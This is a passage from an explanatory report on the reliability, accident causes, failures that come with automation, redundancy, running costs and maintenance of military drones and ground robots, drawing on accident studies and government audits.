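| Air Force, fiscal year 2023 | 2.91 | 1.18 |
| Army, fiscal year 2024 | 1.55 | 1.90 |
| Army, five-year average | 6.03 | 0.99 |

In fiscal 2024 the Gray Eagle had a lower mishap rate than the Army's crewed aircraft, which were having their worst year since 2007. But the Gray Eagle's rate is based on a single mishap in 64,516 hours. Another mishap in autumn 2024 put its rate for the new fiscal year at 10.19. The Gray Eagle's five-year average is a better guide, and it is about six times the crewed average.

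The Air Force recorded nine Class A mishaps with uncrewed aircraft in 2023, seven in 2024 and three by August 2025, according to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025). These counts cover accidents and leave out aircraft that an enemy shot down, so they do not measure how long an aircraft lasts in a war. Houthi forces in Yemen have shot down several Reapers, the Predator's larger successor, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief* reports further losses in the 2026 war with Iran. The counts also give the loss of an empty aircraft the same weight as a crash that kills the crew.

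### How many accidents are the operator's fault?

If operators caused most accidents, automation could prevent many of them. Estimates of the human share of accidents range from about a sixth to four-fifths. Charlotte Adams (2005), an aviation journalist, contrasts the 17% in the Pentagon's 2003 reliability study with the 60% in a 2005 Air Force study. Manning and colleagues and Jaussi and Hoffmann supply the other figures in the table.

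| Study | Accidents | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2003 | US military uncrewed aircraft | 17% |
| Israel, 2001 | Israeli aircraft over 80,000 flight hours | About 20% |
| Manning and colleagues, 2004 | 56 in the US Army | 32% |
| Giese and colleagues, 2013 | 52 Predators and Reapers, 2004–2012 | 42% |
| US Air Force, 2005 | 221 in all the US services, 1994–2003 | 60% |
| Tvaryanas and colleagues, 2006 | 42 in the US Air Force, mostly Predators | 79% |

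The figures vary partly because the researchers did not all define a human cause the same way. The Air Force study in 2005 used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers unsafe acts by the crew, the conditions behind them, poor supervision and decisions by the organisation. Under this system, an accident can have a human cause even if the crew made no mistakes with the controls. The samples also differed, and classifying the accidents was partly subjective. Manning and colleagues used a version of the same system and got about half the Air Force's figure, but they warned that other researchers might classify the same accidents differently.

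A Predator crash in Afghanistan in March 2013 shows how hard it can be to sort accidents by cause. A weather technician advised the crew to leave the area by 10:00 because of an approaching storm. A nearby base expected an attack, so the crew and the technician agreed the aircraft could stay until 10:30. It flew into cloud at 10:35 and crashed after the satellite link failed at 10:39. The accident board blamed lightning and found no human factors. Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that the crew might have left earlier if they had been on board.

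Researchers have disagreed even about what caused the Predator's early accidents. According to Flight International, the Air Force researchers blamed mechanical failure for 12 of the 15 mishaps from 1997 to 2003. In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Williams (2004) found human factors in eight of 12 serious Predator accidents up to 2003. If the two lists overlap as much as their dates suggest, the Air Force researchers blamed mechanical failure for at least five of the accidents in which Williams found human factors. Williams allowed an accident to have more than one cause, which explains at least part of the difference.

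The Air Force researchers blamed people for 12 of 15 mishaps from 2004 to 2006, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Since the same team compared the two periods, the change is more believable than either figure alone. It doesn't prove that the crews got worse, because operators' share of failures also rises when hardware improves. In the example at the start, operator errors cause 29% of failures under direct control. If hardware failures fell from 0.05 to 0.01 an hour and operator errors stayed the same, that share would rise to 67%. The Predator fleet was also flying many more hours by then, which gave crews more chances to make errors.

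### Landing by hand and by computer

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from landings, because some uncrewed aircraft land under manual control and others land themselves. Williams looked at five types of aircraft.

The Hunter and the Navy's smaller Pioneer needed an external pilot, who stood by the runway with a controller like those for model aircraft. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, left and right were reversed from the pilot's point of view. The Predator's pilot sat in a ground station with a joystick and pedals and saw ahead through a camera with a 30-degree field of view. The Army's Shadow took off from a launcher and landed automatically. Its operator had no view of the landing, even by camera, and stopped the engine when an observer reported that the aircraft was down. The Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance aircraft, flew its whole mission, including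 take-off and landing, from a stored plan.

| Aircraft | Landing | Accidents | Human factors | Aircraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | External pilot | 32 | 47% | 50% |
| Pioneer | External pilot | 239 | 28% | 65% |
| Predator | Pilot in ground station | 12 | 67% | 42% |
| Shadow | Automatic | 24 | 21% | 42%, plus 25% in the landing system |
| Global Hawk | Automatic | 3 | 1 accident | 1 accident |

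Automating the Shadow's landings replaced one cause of accidents with another that made up a similar share. Errors by the external pilot during landing contributed to seven of the Hunter's 32 accidents (22%) and 46 of the Pioneer's 239 (19%). The Shadow had no external pilot, but its landing system failed in six of 24 accidents (25%). Its low share of accidents involving human error therefore doesn't show that automation made landings safer. Landings may still have become safer if the overall accident rate fell, but Williams doesn't give accident rates for each type of aircraft.

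As he left office, John Young, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, criticised the Air Force for not giving the Predator automatic landing, and called this a leading cause of the aircraft's losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine defended the service, arguing that no suitable system was available because the Global Hawk's was too heavy. The Air Force had also reduced landing accidents by moving the landing crews close to the runway, which removed the delay in sending commands from the United States. Young's case looks overstated, since only 15% of the Predator accidents in the Pentagon's 2009 figures happened during landing.

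The Reaper later got automatic landing, which operational test pilots first tried in February 2021 (Rio Rosado, 2021, *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*). Before 2021, a Reaper needed a ground station within line of sight to take off and land (Scofield, 2022, *NY Air Guard tests new MQ-9 remote landing and takeoff capability*). The Air Force had six Class A mishaps with uncrewed aircraft a year from 2019 to 2021, four in 2022, nine in 2023 and seven in 2024. These counts don't suggest a large improvement, but they are weak evidence because they cover several types of aircraft and don't show how many landings were automatic.

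Automatic landing also does not prevent crashes caused by worn parts. The Reaper in the Mediterranean crashed because its propeller fell off. Investigators pointed to a retaining ring with a "history of excessive wear and failure". The ring was due for replacement at 3,000 flight hours, and the aircraft had flown only about half that.

The Shadow and the Gray Eagle both land themselves, but their mishap rates differ widely, which is the best evidence that something other than landing matters more. In fiscal 2024 the Shadow had 123 Class A, B or C mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, while the Gray Eagle had 4.65. The Shadow that Williams described weighed 330 pounds (150 kg), and the Predator, from which the Gray Eagle derives, weighed 2,250 pounds (1,020 kg). According to the U.S. Army's *Gray Eagle Armed Persistence*, which reads like an advertisement, the Gray Eagle has three sets of flight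 electronics and a fault-tolerant control system. A small aircraft has little room for such backups, and rough weather affects it more.

Hand landing is hard to judge from these accidents because the operators and the records also differed between services. The Air Force gave the Predator to trained pilots, while the other services mostly used enlisted operators who weren't pilots. That difference may matter less than it seems, since Charlotte Adams reports that experienced pilots made as many errors of judgment as operators with no flying background. Williams had only the most serious accidents for the Predator, but also minor ones for the Army and Navy types, often with just a sentence on each. Still, the external pilots' landing errors were frequent and easy to recognise, so automating their job was sensible even if the first automatic system had its own faults.

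### Failures that come with autonomy

A supervised machine can work exactly as designed and still crash if it has the wrong information. In November 2000 a Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, was hovering at 500 feet (150 metres). Someone had damaged its antennas on the ground, and its radar altimeter read two feet. When commanded to land, it descended two feet, registered a landing, switched off its engine and crashed. A person looking out of a window would have seen that the aircraft was still high in the air. A second sensor, such as a switch that closes when the landing gear takes the aircraft's weight, might also have revealed the error.

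Ground robots' sensors have similar weaknesses. Mud can cover a camera, glare from a low sun can wash out its image, and a laser scanner can register dust or tall grass as a wall. A sensor that stops working altogether is less dangerous than one that keeps giving believable but wrong readings, as the Fire Scout's altimeter did, because the software can detect a missing signal and stop the robot. An operator driving a robot directly will usually stop it as soon as they notice the camera is blind, whereas a robot under supervisory control may keep going until the error causes a problem.

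Errors can also enter during planning, before the machine moves. In December 1999 a Global Hawk landed at an alternate airport because of a temperature problem. When the crew told it to taxi, it accelerated towards 155 knots (287 km/h), ran off the runway at a turn and collapsed its nose gear. A bug in the planning software had put that speed into the mission plan, a mistake that a driver controlling the throttle directly would have been very unlikely to make. Nobody had caught the error, although writing and validating a plan took three to five weeks, and the crew had no display of the speed the aircraft was about to use.

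Several accidents have happened while control of an aircraft was being handed from one ground station to another. After one Shadow crashed, its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the aircraft's damaged antenna never received it. The command remained pending at the station, which sent it to a second Shadow after taking control of that aircraft as it came in to land. The second Shadow also crashed. In a Predator handover, the crew did the checklist in the wrong order and turned off both the engine and the stability system. In a Coast Guard trial, a fuel switch in the wrong position at the receiving station stopped an aircraft's engine, but there was enough height to restart it.

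Investigators would classify several of these failures as human error, since the crews did skip steps. But a pilot sitting in the aircraft could hardly make such errors, because he or she has only one set of controls. Williams recommends that a control station show its operator the commands it will send as soon as it takes over.

Software also adds the risk that many robots will fail at once, because every robot in a fleet may run the same program. Suppose ten robots each have an independent 10% chance of failing on a mission. The chance that five or more fail on the same mission is about one in 600. If a software fault also stops all ten on one mission in a hundred, perhaps because of an unusual date or a missing map tile, each robot's chance of failing rises only to about 11%, so the MTBF hardly changes. But losing at least half the fleet on the same mission becomes more than six times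 as likely.

Because operators differ, ten drivers are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same morning, but a fault in a shared program can affect every robot that runs it. A correction to the program can also help all of those robots overnight, rather than just one driver. An army can limit the danger of a faulty update by installing each new version on a few robots first and keeping the old version ready to reinstall.

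### Spare computers

Engineers protect against single failures with redundancy, which means fitting spare parts that can take over. A common arrangement uses three computers and follows any two that agree. If each has a chance $p$ of failing during a mission, and they fail independently, the chance of losing at least two is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is about 0.03%, or one mission in 3,400 instead of one in 100.

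The benefit shrinks if the computers can fail together. If 5% of each computer's failures come from a fault that affects all three, such as a bug in their common software, the system fails about once in 1,300 missions. Shared faults then cause about two-thirds of the failures, and a fourth identical computer would prevent almost none of them. A separately written program or a different kind of sensor would help more.

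Redundancy also adds repair work, because three computers need about three times as many repairs as one, even though most of their faults no longer stop the mission. Early uncrewed aircraft often lacked redundancy, to save money. Dyke Weatherington, a Pentagon official, told the journalist Norris that in trying to make the aircraft cheaper, "we have cut corners and that has reduced reliability". Williams gives wooden propellers and poor sealing against water as examples.

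### Falling back to manual control

The operator can also serve as the spare. If the operator rescues the robot from a fraction $c$ of the failures in its added equipment, only the rest count:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{hardware}} + (1-c)\,\lambda_{\text{added}} + \lambda_{\text{operator}}$$

In the example at the start, an operator who rescues the robot four times out of five reduces the total from 0.065 to 0.057 failures an hour, which raises the MTBF to 17.5 hours. If jamming cuts the link, $c$ drops to zero. It also falls if the operator has watched for so long that they are out of practice or have lost track of events.

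Some controls made rescuing an aircraft unnecessarily hard. The early Predator's joystick had no effect while the autopilot was on, and turning the autopilot off took the pilot through four menus and about seven seconds. At its cruising speed of 70 knots, the aircraft flew about 250 metres in that time. The main flight display didn't show whether the autopilot was on.

In June 2016, a new crew was working through the checklist for taking control of a Reaper over Nevada when the autopilot began to climb, because the aircraft was at 8,500 feet and the autopilot's minimum altitude was 9,000. The pilot thought something had gone wrong and used a quick command meant for landing. The command switched off the autopilot, as the pilot wanted, but also the automatic protection against stalling (flying too slowly for the wings to hold the aircraft up). The pilot reduced power, returned to the checklist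 and missed the stall warnings. About two minutes after the handover, the aircraft stalled and spiralled into the ground.

The autopilot had been working correctly. The pilot needed to see why the aircraft was climbing and to be able to stop the climb without losing the stall protection. A remote pilot also can't feel an aircraft slow down or hear the airflow change. Charlotte Adams cites a NASA review which found that playing the aircraft's sound in the ground station "potentially saved the UAVs in some cases".

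A good fallback gives up as little automation as possible. If a ground robot's route planner fails, the operator can set nearer destinations while the robot still avoids obstacles. If the obstacle sensor also fails, the operator can drive slowly by video, and if the video fails, the robot can stop. Each step needs less working equipment than the one before, and each except stopping needs more work from the operator.

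Walking robots and quadcopters can't follow that sequence to the end. An operator can steer them but can't balance them, so if the computer that balances them fails, only another computer can replace it.

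## What do supervised robots cost to buy, repair and support?

A backup computer makes a robot more expensive and gives technicians more to maintain. So do the sensors and software that let one person supervise several robots. Whether they pay for themselves depends largely on how much operator time they save and how long the robot lasts.

### The cost of an hour's work

A simple way to compare robots is to work out what it costs to run one for an hour:

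$$\text{cost per robot-hour} = \frac{w}{n} + \frac{P}{L} + m$$

Here $w$ is the hourly cost of an operator, $n$ is the number of robots each operator controls, $P$ is the robot's price, $L$ is its expected life in hours, and $m$ is its hourly upkeep cost.

Suppose a hand-driven robot costs $20,000 and needs its own operator, who costs $60 an hour. An autonomous version costs $60,000 but shares an operator with three other robots. The table leaves out upkeep.

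| Cost per robot-hour | Hand-driven | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | $60 | $15 |
| Price, spread over 1,000 hours | $20 | $60 |
| **Total for a 1,000-hour life** | **$80** | **$75** |
| Price, spread over 200 hours | $100 | $300 |
| **Total for a 200-hour life** | **$160** | **$315** |

Over 1,000 hours the autonomous robot is slightly cheaper than the hand-driven one, because it saves $45 an hour on operators and adds $40 an hour for the machine. If combat cuts both robots' lives to 200 hours, the autonomous one costs almost twice as much. The two cost the same if both last about 890 hours. Giving each operator more robots wouldn't make the autonomous robot cheaper in combat, since it would cost $300 an hour even if supervision were free. To match a hand-driven robot that lasts 200 hours, it would need to last about 414.

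Upkeep can also reverse the peacetime result. The autonomous robot's $5 advantage disappears if it needs five more minutes of a technician's time for each hour of operation, at the same $60 an hour.

### What the hourly cost leaves out

The biggest omission is soldiers' lives. *Small Ground Robots Effectiveness and Acquisition Strategy*, a study by Bedell, a US Army colonel, from around 2010, describes a simulation of an infantry company fighting in Baghdad with one small robot per squad. The company had 57% fewer casualties than one without robots, but its operations took up to 40% longer. Bedell was arguing for buying the robots, and the result depends on how the programmers made the enemy behave. But even a much smaller reduction in casualties would matter more to most commanders than the difference between $160 and $315 an hour.

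The simulated robots were hand-driven, so this is evidence for using robots but provides little evidence about automating them. Automation saves more lives only if it makes the robot better at its job, lets the operator stay farther from danger or puts fewer people near the front. Bedell notes that an operator near the enemy can't watch their own surroundings, so the unit has to assign another soldier as a guard. If the guard also costs $60 an hour, the hand-driven robot's 200-hour figure rises to $220. The autonomous robot's figure rises less, to $330, because four robots share one operator and one guard.

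The formula also assumes that an army can always find another operator for $60. An army with 100 trained operators can run 100 hand-driven robots or 400 supervised ones. If it can't train more operators in time, it may be right to pay $315 an hour for the extra robots.

### LS3, the robot mule

The Legged Squad Support System (LS3), BigDog's larger successor, had problems that a price per hour doesn't measure. US soldiers on foot may carry more than 100 pounds (45 kg) each. DARPA's *LS3* describes a four-legged robot that would carry 400 pounds (180 kg) of a squad's equipment over the same ground as the soldiers and recharge the squad's radio batteries.

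LS3 was meant to work without a driver. In one setting, it would follow its leader's path as closely as possible. In another, it would stay with the leader but choose its own way round obstacles, so the leader wouldn't have to think about where the robot could walk. It was also meant to walk to a GPS point by itself.

*Marine Corps Shelves Futuristic Robo-Mule Due to Noise Concerns* (Hodge Seck, 2015) reports that Boston Dynamics received a two-and-a-half-year contract worth $32 million and another worth almost $10 million in 2013. The second paid for work on spoken and visual commands, a quieter power supply and better protection against small-arms fire.

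The LS3 prototype climbed and descended a hill in January 2012, and two years of tests with Marines and soldiers began that July. In summer 2014, Marines took LS3 on patrols during Rim of the Pacific, a large military exercise. It obeyed commands and crossed rough ground, but its petrol engine sounded like a lawnmower. Kyle Olson, a spokesman for the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, said the Marines saw "a loud robot that's going to give away their position".

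The laboratory also couldn't say clearly who would repair LS3 if it broke down, how they would do it, or how the robot would fit into an ordinary patrol. A squad far from a road couldn't have carried it back, so the Marines would have had to guard it until a technician arrived, or abandon it and divide its 400 pounds of equipment among themselves.

The team spent the last of the money on Spot, an electric robot the size of a large dog, which Marines tested in Virginia in September 2015. Spot was quiet, but it could carry only about 40 pounds (18 kg), a tenth of LS3's load. It also lacked LS3's autonomy, so a person had to steer it with a controller, which left little supervisory control. Both robots went into storage with no further tests planned. The laboratory gave noise as the main reason for ending the project, and there is no sign that the repair problem alone would have ended it.

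### Cheap aircraft, frequent crashes

A cheaper machine can cost more per hour if it doesn't last as long. In the early 2000s a Pentagon study found that too much emphasis on affordability had made uncrewed aircraft less reliable. Dyke Weatherington, an official, told Flight International that "component quality has been sacrificed". Propulsion problems caused 37% of losses among the smaller US tactical aircraft, and flight-control problems caused another 26%.

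The study put the Predator's mishap rate at 34 per 100,000 flight hours. If every mishap destroyed the aircraft, losses would cost $340 per flight hour for every $1 million of the aircraft's price. The Pentagon's goal for tactical aircraft was a rate of 15 to 20 by 2010. At a rate of 15, losses would cost $150 per flight hour, so a buyer could pay about 2.3 times as much for the more reliable aircraft without spending more on crashes. The real limit is lower because aircraft also wear out or get shot down, and more expensive ones cost more to replace.

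Reliability matters most for expensive aircraft. Three Global Hawks crashed in the fleet's first 3,308 flight hours, a loss of about $900 per flight hour for every $1 million of the aircraft's price. Three accidents with a new aircraft are too few to give a dependable rate, but at anything close to this rate, backup equipment would quickly pay for itself.

A small, cheap aircraft has to fly through the same rain as a large one because, as Weatherington put it, "Raindrops do not scale". Better sealing and ice protection make the aircraft heavier and more expensive, but leaving them out limits the weather it can fly in.

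### Ten thousand robots in a hurry

Urgent buying can put robots in the field before anyone has planned how to support them. Bedell reports that the US military had sent well over 10,000 ground robots to Iraq and Afghanistan by late 2009, almost all of them hand-driven. It bought about 80% of them through a fast process for urgent needs, which bypassed the usual planning for a machine's whole life. These figures come from interviews with officers, so they are approximate.

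The fast process got robots to units facing roadside bombs. But many of those units first trained with the robots at a combat training centre or after arriving in the war zone, and they had no manuals or simulators. Commanders had to set up special repair facilities. Learning to drive a robot was quick, but learning to repair the various models took 10 to 12 weeks. The technicians spent a year on repairs and then went back to their old jobs. The Army and Marine Corps kept no record of who had the skills. In Afghanistan, transport problems delayed repairs further.

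Bedell wanted the Army to make 50 small robots standard equipment in each of 29 infantry brigades. At the projected price of nearly $100,000 each, the robots alone would have cost about $145 million. Bedell ranked this plan against two alternatives for cost, readiness and ease of management, then added up the ranks. The plan beat continuing as before by seven points to six. This narrow win is weak support for the plan, because ranks don't show how much more one option costs than another, and Bedell didn't yet know the costs. A stronger argument for it is that soldiers should train with the robots they will take to war.

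Planning everything in advance also takes time. Major weapon programmes now take an average of more than 12 years to deliver a first usable version, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US government spending for Congress. In a separate assessment, GAO contrasts this with commercial technology cycles "measured in months". A robot that took 12 years to deliver would have a support plan, but its electronics would be very old unless its designers had kept replacing them during development.

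### Keeping the electronics working

Autonomy makes faults harder to trace because each symptom has more possible causes. If a hand-driven robot keeps pulling to the left, the technician checks the tracks, the motors and the joystick. In a supervised robot, the cause could also be a bent camera mount, a wrong map or a software bug. If eight parts are equally likely to be at fault, a technician who swaps them one at a time will swap four or five on average before the fault disappears. If each built-in test can rule out half of the remaining parts, three tests are enough. However, engineers have to design those tests, and a fault that appears only when the robot is hot or shaking may not show up in the workshop.

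Sensors also need calibration, which means measuring exactly where each one points and using software to correct any error. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, the robot will place an obstacle 20 metres away about 35 centimetres to one side. A person driving by video might not notice, but navigation software could steer the robot into a gatepost. Technicians therefore need to recalibrate a camera after replacing it or after a hard knock, often by photographing a printed pattern of known size with it.

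Most field units can't repair circuit boards, so they need spares. Suppose a unit has 50 robots that each run 500 hours a year, and each robot has a board that fails once every 5,000 hours on average. The unit will need about five replacements a year. Now suppose the manufacturer is about to stop making a chip on that board, and the army wants to keep the robots for another 15 years. It can buy about 75 boards at once, or it can pay engineers to redesign the board around a newer chip and retest it. If it buys too few boards, it will have to strip working robots for parts, but it will have wasted money on unused boards if the enemy destroys the robots.

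Parts can become obsolete before a machine enters service. The Navy doesn't expect its MQ-25, an uncrewed aircraft that refuels other aircraft in flight, to be ready for operations until 2029. According to Legis1, GAO already attributes some of the MQ-25's cost growth to replacing obsolete parts.

Maintenance becomes harder when engineers add autonomy to an existing vehicle, because the new computers and the old machinery come from different suppliers. NCMS, a US manufacturing research consortium, says maintaining such vehicles is "usually an afterthought".

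### Updating and retesting software

Software doesn't wear out, but engineers have to keep changing it to fix bugs, support new parts and respond to new threats. They also have to retest it after each change, because fixing one problem can cause another. For example, a change that helps a robot detect snow-covered rocks may also make it stop for harmless piles of snow.

Getting a finished update onto every machine can be hard. The US Army's Common Remotely Operated Weapons Station (CROWS) is a gun mount that a soldier controls from inside a vehicle. It can damage itself if the soldier switches it on without releasing the locks that hold it still during travel, so the Army prepared a software update that warns the soldier. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026) reports that the Army released the update in August 2024, 18 months later than planned, and gave units 120 days to install it. By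 July 2025, units had reported installing it on fewer than half of the systems.

The Army hadn't been monitoring progress until GAO asked. Officials said there might also have been too few people to install the software and too little money to ship the discs. GAO estimates that finishing the installation would save more than $130 million over the roughly 30 years that CROWS has left. The warning is simple and a soldier still operates the gun directly, whereas a supervised robot has far more software to keep up to date.

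Operating and support costs, which include crews, fuel and repairs, make up about 70% of the lifetime cost of a US weapon system. That average covers ships and crewed aircraft, so it is a poor guide to a small robot, but large uncrewed aircraft are also expensive to support. The Army's 2023 estimate for supporting the Gray Eagle was 31%, or $4.6 billion, higher than its 2017 estimate. The 2017 estimate left out some of the contractors' engineering work on hardware and software. The Army also planned to keep the aircraft for six more years, and crew and maintenance costs had risen. GAO doesn't say how much each of these changes added. Extra years of service raise the total but not necessarily the cost per flight hour, which probably rose by less than 31%.

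Retrofitting can cost far more than routine updates. The Navy's MQ-4C Triton is a maritime surveillance aircraft derived from the Global Hawk. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-4C Triton* (2025) found that the Navy had spent $83.1 million to bring two Tritons up to the latest version. The 20 aircraft delivered by March 2025 still had faults that could prevent them from completing missions. In 2023, the Navy had declared the Triton ready for operations before full operational testing because it considered the aircraft useful despite the faults.

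The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, judged the 2023 version of the MQ-4C Triton unlikely to be reliable enough to fly as often as planned. The Navy has since put five more versions into service without testing their effectiveness or reliability under operational conditions, according to the office's report *MQ-4C Triton*. DOT&E's update on some of these later versions is classified, so the public evidence doesn't show whether the aircraft has improved.

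Automation has also shrunk the Triton's crew less than one might expect for an uncrewed aircraft. Each ground station has a crew of five: one person operates the aircraft, one coordinates the mission, and three handle the sensors and intelligence. Even if software did all the flying, the Navy would still need the other four.

### Who may repair a robot?

A technician with the skills and spare parts for a repair may still lack the necessary information or permission. The Pentagon's rights to use and share a contractor's drawings, manuals and software, called "data rights", depend mostly on who paid for the development and what the contract says.

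GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) examined five crewed weapon systems and found that gaps in the military's data rights had left it dependent on single suppliers. Officials said this could raise costs and slow repairs. The law gives the Pentagon unlimited rights to data it needs for operation and maintenance, but not to "detailed manufacturing or process data", and the Pentagon and its contractors may disagree about which category some data falls into. According to CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench*, the Army didn't buy the necessary rights for its Stryker armoured vehicles at the start, and later it couldn't repair or modify them or get competing bids for parts.

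Autonomous robots are likely to make this dependence worse. A mechanic who has a manual and a spare part can replace a broken track. But an engineer who has to correct software that misjudges slopes needs the source code (the program as people write and edit it) and the tools that turn it into a working program. If the software learned from examples, the engineer may need those examples too. A manufacturer can also design a robot to reject a replacement board until the manufacturer's software approves it.

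*Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) explains that manufacturers fear losing revenue and control of their designs. GAO warns that asking for more data than necessary can raise the price or discourage contractors from bidding. An army would do better to decide which repairs its own people will make and buy the rights for those while companies are still competing for the contract.

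The dispute was still going on in late 2026. In June, a House committee advanced right-to-repair measures in its annual defence bill (D'Urso 2026, The Aviationist). In July, the Marine Corps' second-in-command complained in a letter about the effects of contractors' limits on repair data, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines 'significant' issues* (2026).

The U.S. Air Force is trying to avoid depending on one supplier for its collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it awarded separate contracts for the aircraft and their mission software, an approach it calls "software sold separately", as quoted by Chomsky in *U.S. Air Force awards contracts for CCA Increment 1 aircraft*. The Air Force says six companies will compete to supply the software, and that it has tested a common design meant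 to let it combine technology from different companies.

Competition could lower the price of the software and make a poor supplier easier to replace. It also requires more testing, since three kinds of aircraft and six programs would make 18 combinations. If an aircraft turns the wrong way, the company that built it and the company that wrote the software may each blame the other.

### Robots to lose and robots to keep

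How much repair and support a robot deserves depends heavily on its price.

| Machine | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| 3DR Solo, a quadcopter in the OFFSET swarm | $750 |
| UVify IFO-S, an OFFSET quadcopter that can work indoors | $3,900 |
| Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle, around 2010 | nearly $100,000 (projected) |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | $25 million (target) |
| MQ-25 | $255.8 million |

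These prices aren't strictly comparable. Shephard's *Focus on economy over capability highlights the cost imperative for CCA success* attributes the $25 million target to former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall. That target is per airframe and may not include the software, which is sold separately. The MQ-25 figure appears to be the cost of the whole programme, including development, divided by about 76 aircraft.

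The OFFSET prices come from Adams and colleagues, whose team had about 200 real vehicles. The whole set would have cost less than $800,000 even if every vehicle had been the most expensive model. The indoor models, which needed better sensors and computers to map their surroundings, cost between $2,700 and $3,900. The two outdoor quadcopters cost $750 and $2,300.

In a war where enemy fire destroys most robots before they wear out, a repaired robot will last about as long as a new one, so a repair is worthwhile if it costs less than a replacement. Four hours of a technician's time at $60 an hour costs almost a third of the price of a $750 quadcopter, before any parts, while weeks of work by a whole team can cost far less than a new $25 million aircraft.

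The same reasoning applies to backup equipment. If an air force loses one $25 million aircraft every 10,000 flight hours, the losses average $2,500 per flight hour, so equipment that halves them is worth up to $1,250 per flight hour. On a $750 quadcopter, a second computer and set of sensors could easily cost more than another quadcopter.

Many of Ukraine's small attack drones are meant to fly only once, so their cost is better measured per hit than per hour of life. The average cost of a hit is the drone's price divided by its chance of hitting the target. Suppose a $500 hand-flown drone hits one time in five, and a $1,000 drone with automatic guidance hits one time in two. A hit then costs an average of $2,500 with the hand-flown drone and $2,000 with the guided one. Autonomy can therefore be worth buying even for a drone that lasts only a few minutes, if jamming or pilot error would otherwise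 waste most of the drones.

Software also costs less per machine when more machines use it. A program that costs $10 million to develop adds $100 to the price of each of 100,000 drones, but $100,000 to each of 100 aircraft. Each drone still needs its own camera and processor, so those costs don't fall in the same way.

Treating drones as expendable removes most of the repair work, but they still need other support. An army that stores 10,000 drones for a future war has to replace ageing batteries, install software updates and change the radios when an enemy learns to jam them. It also needs factories that can replace drones as fast as its units use them up, with a steady supply of the same chips.
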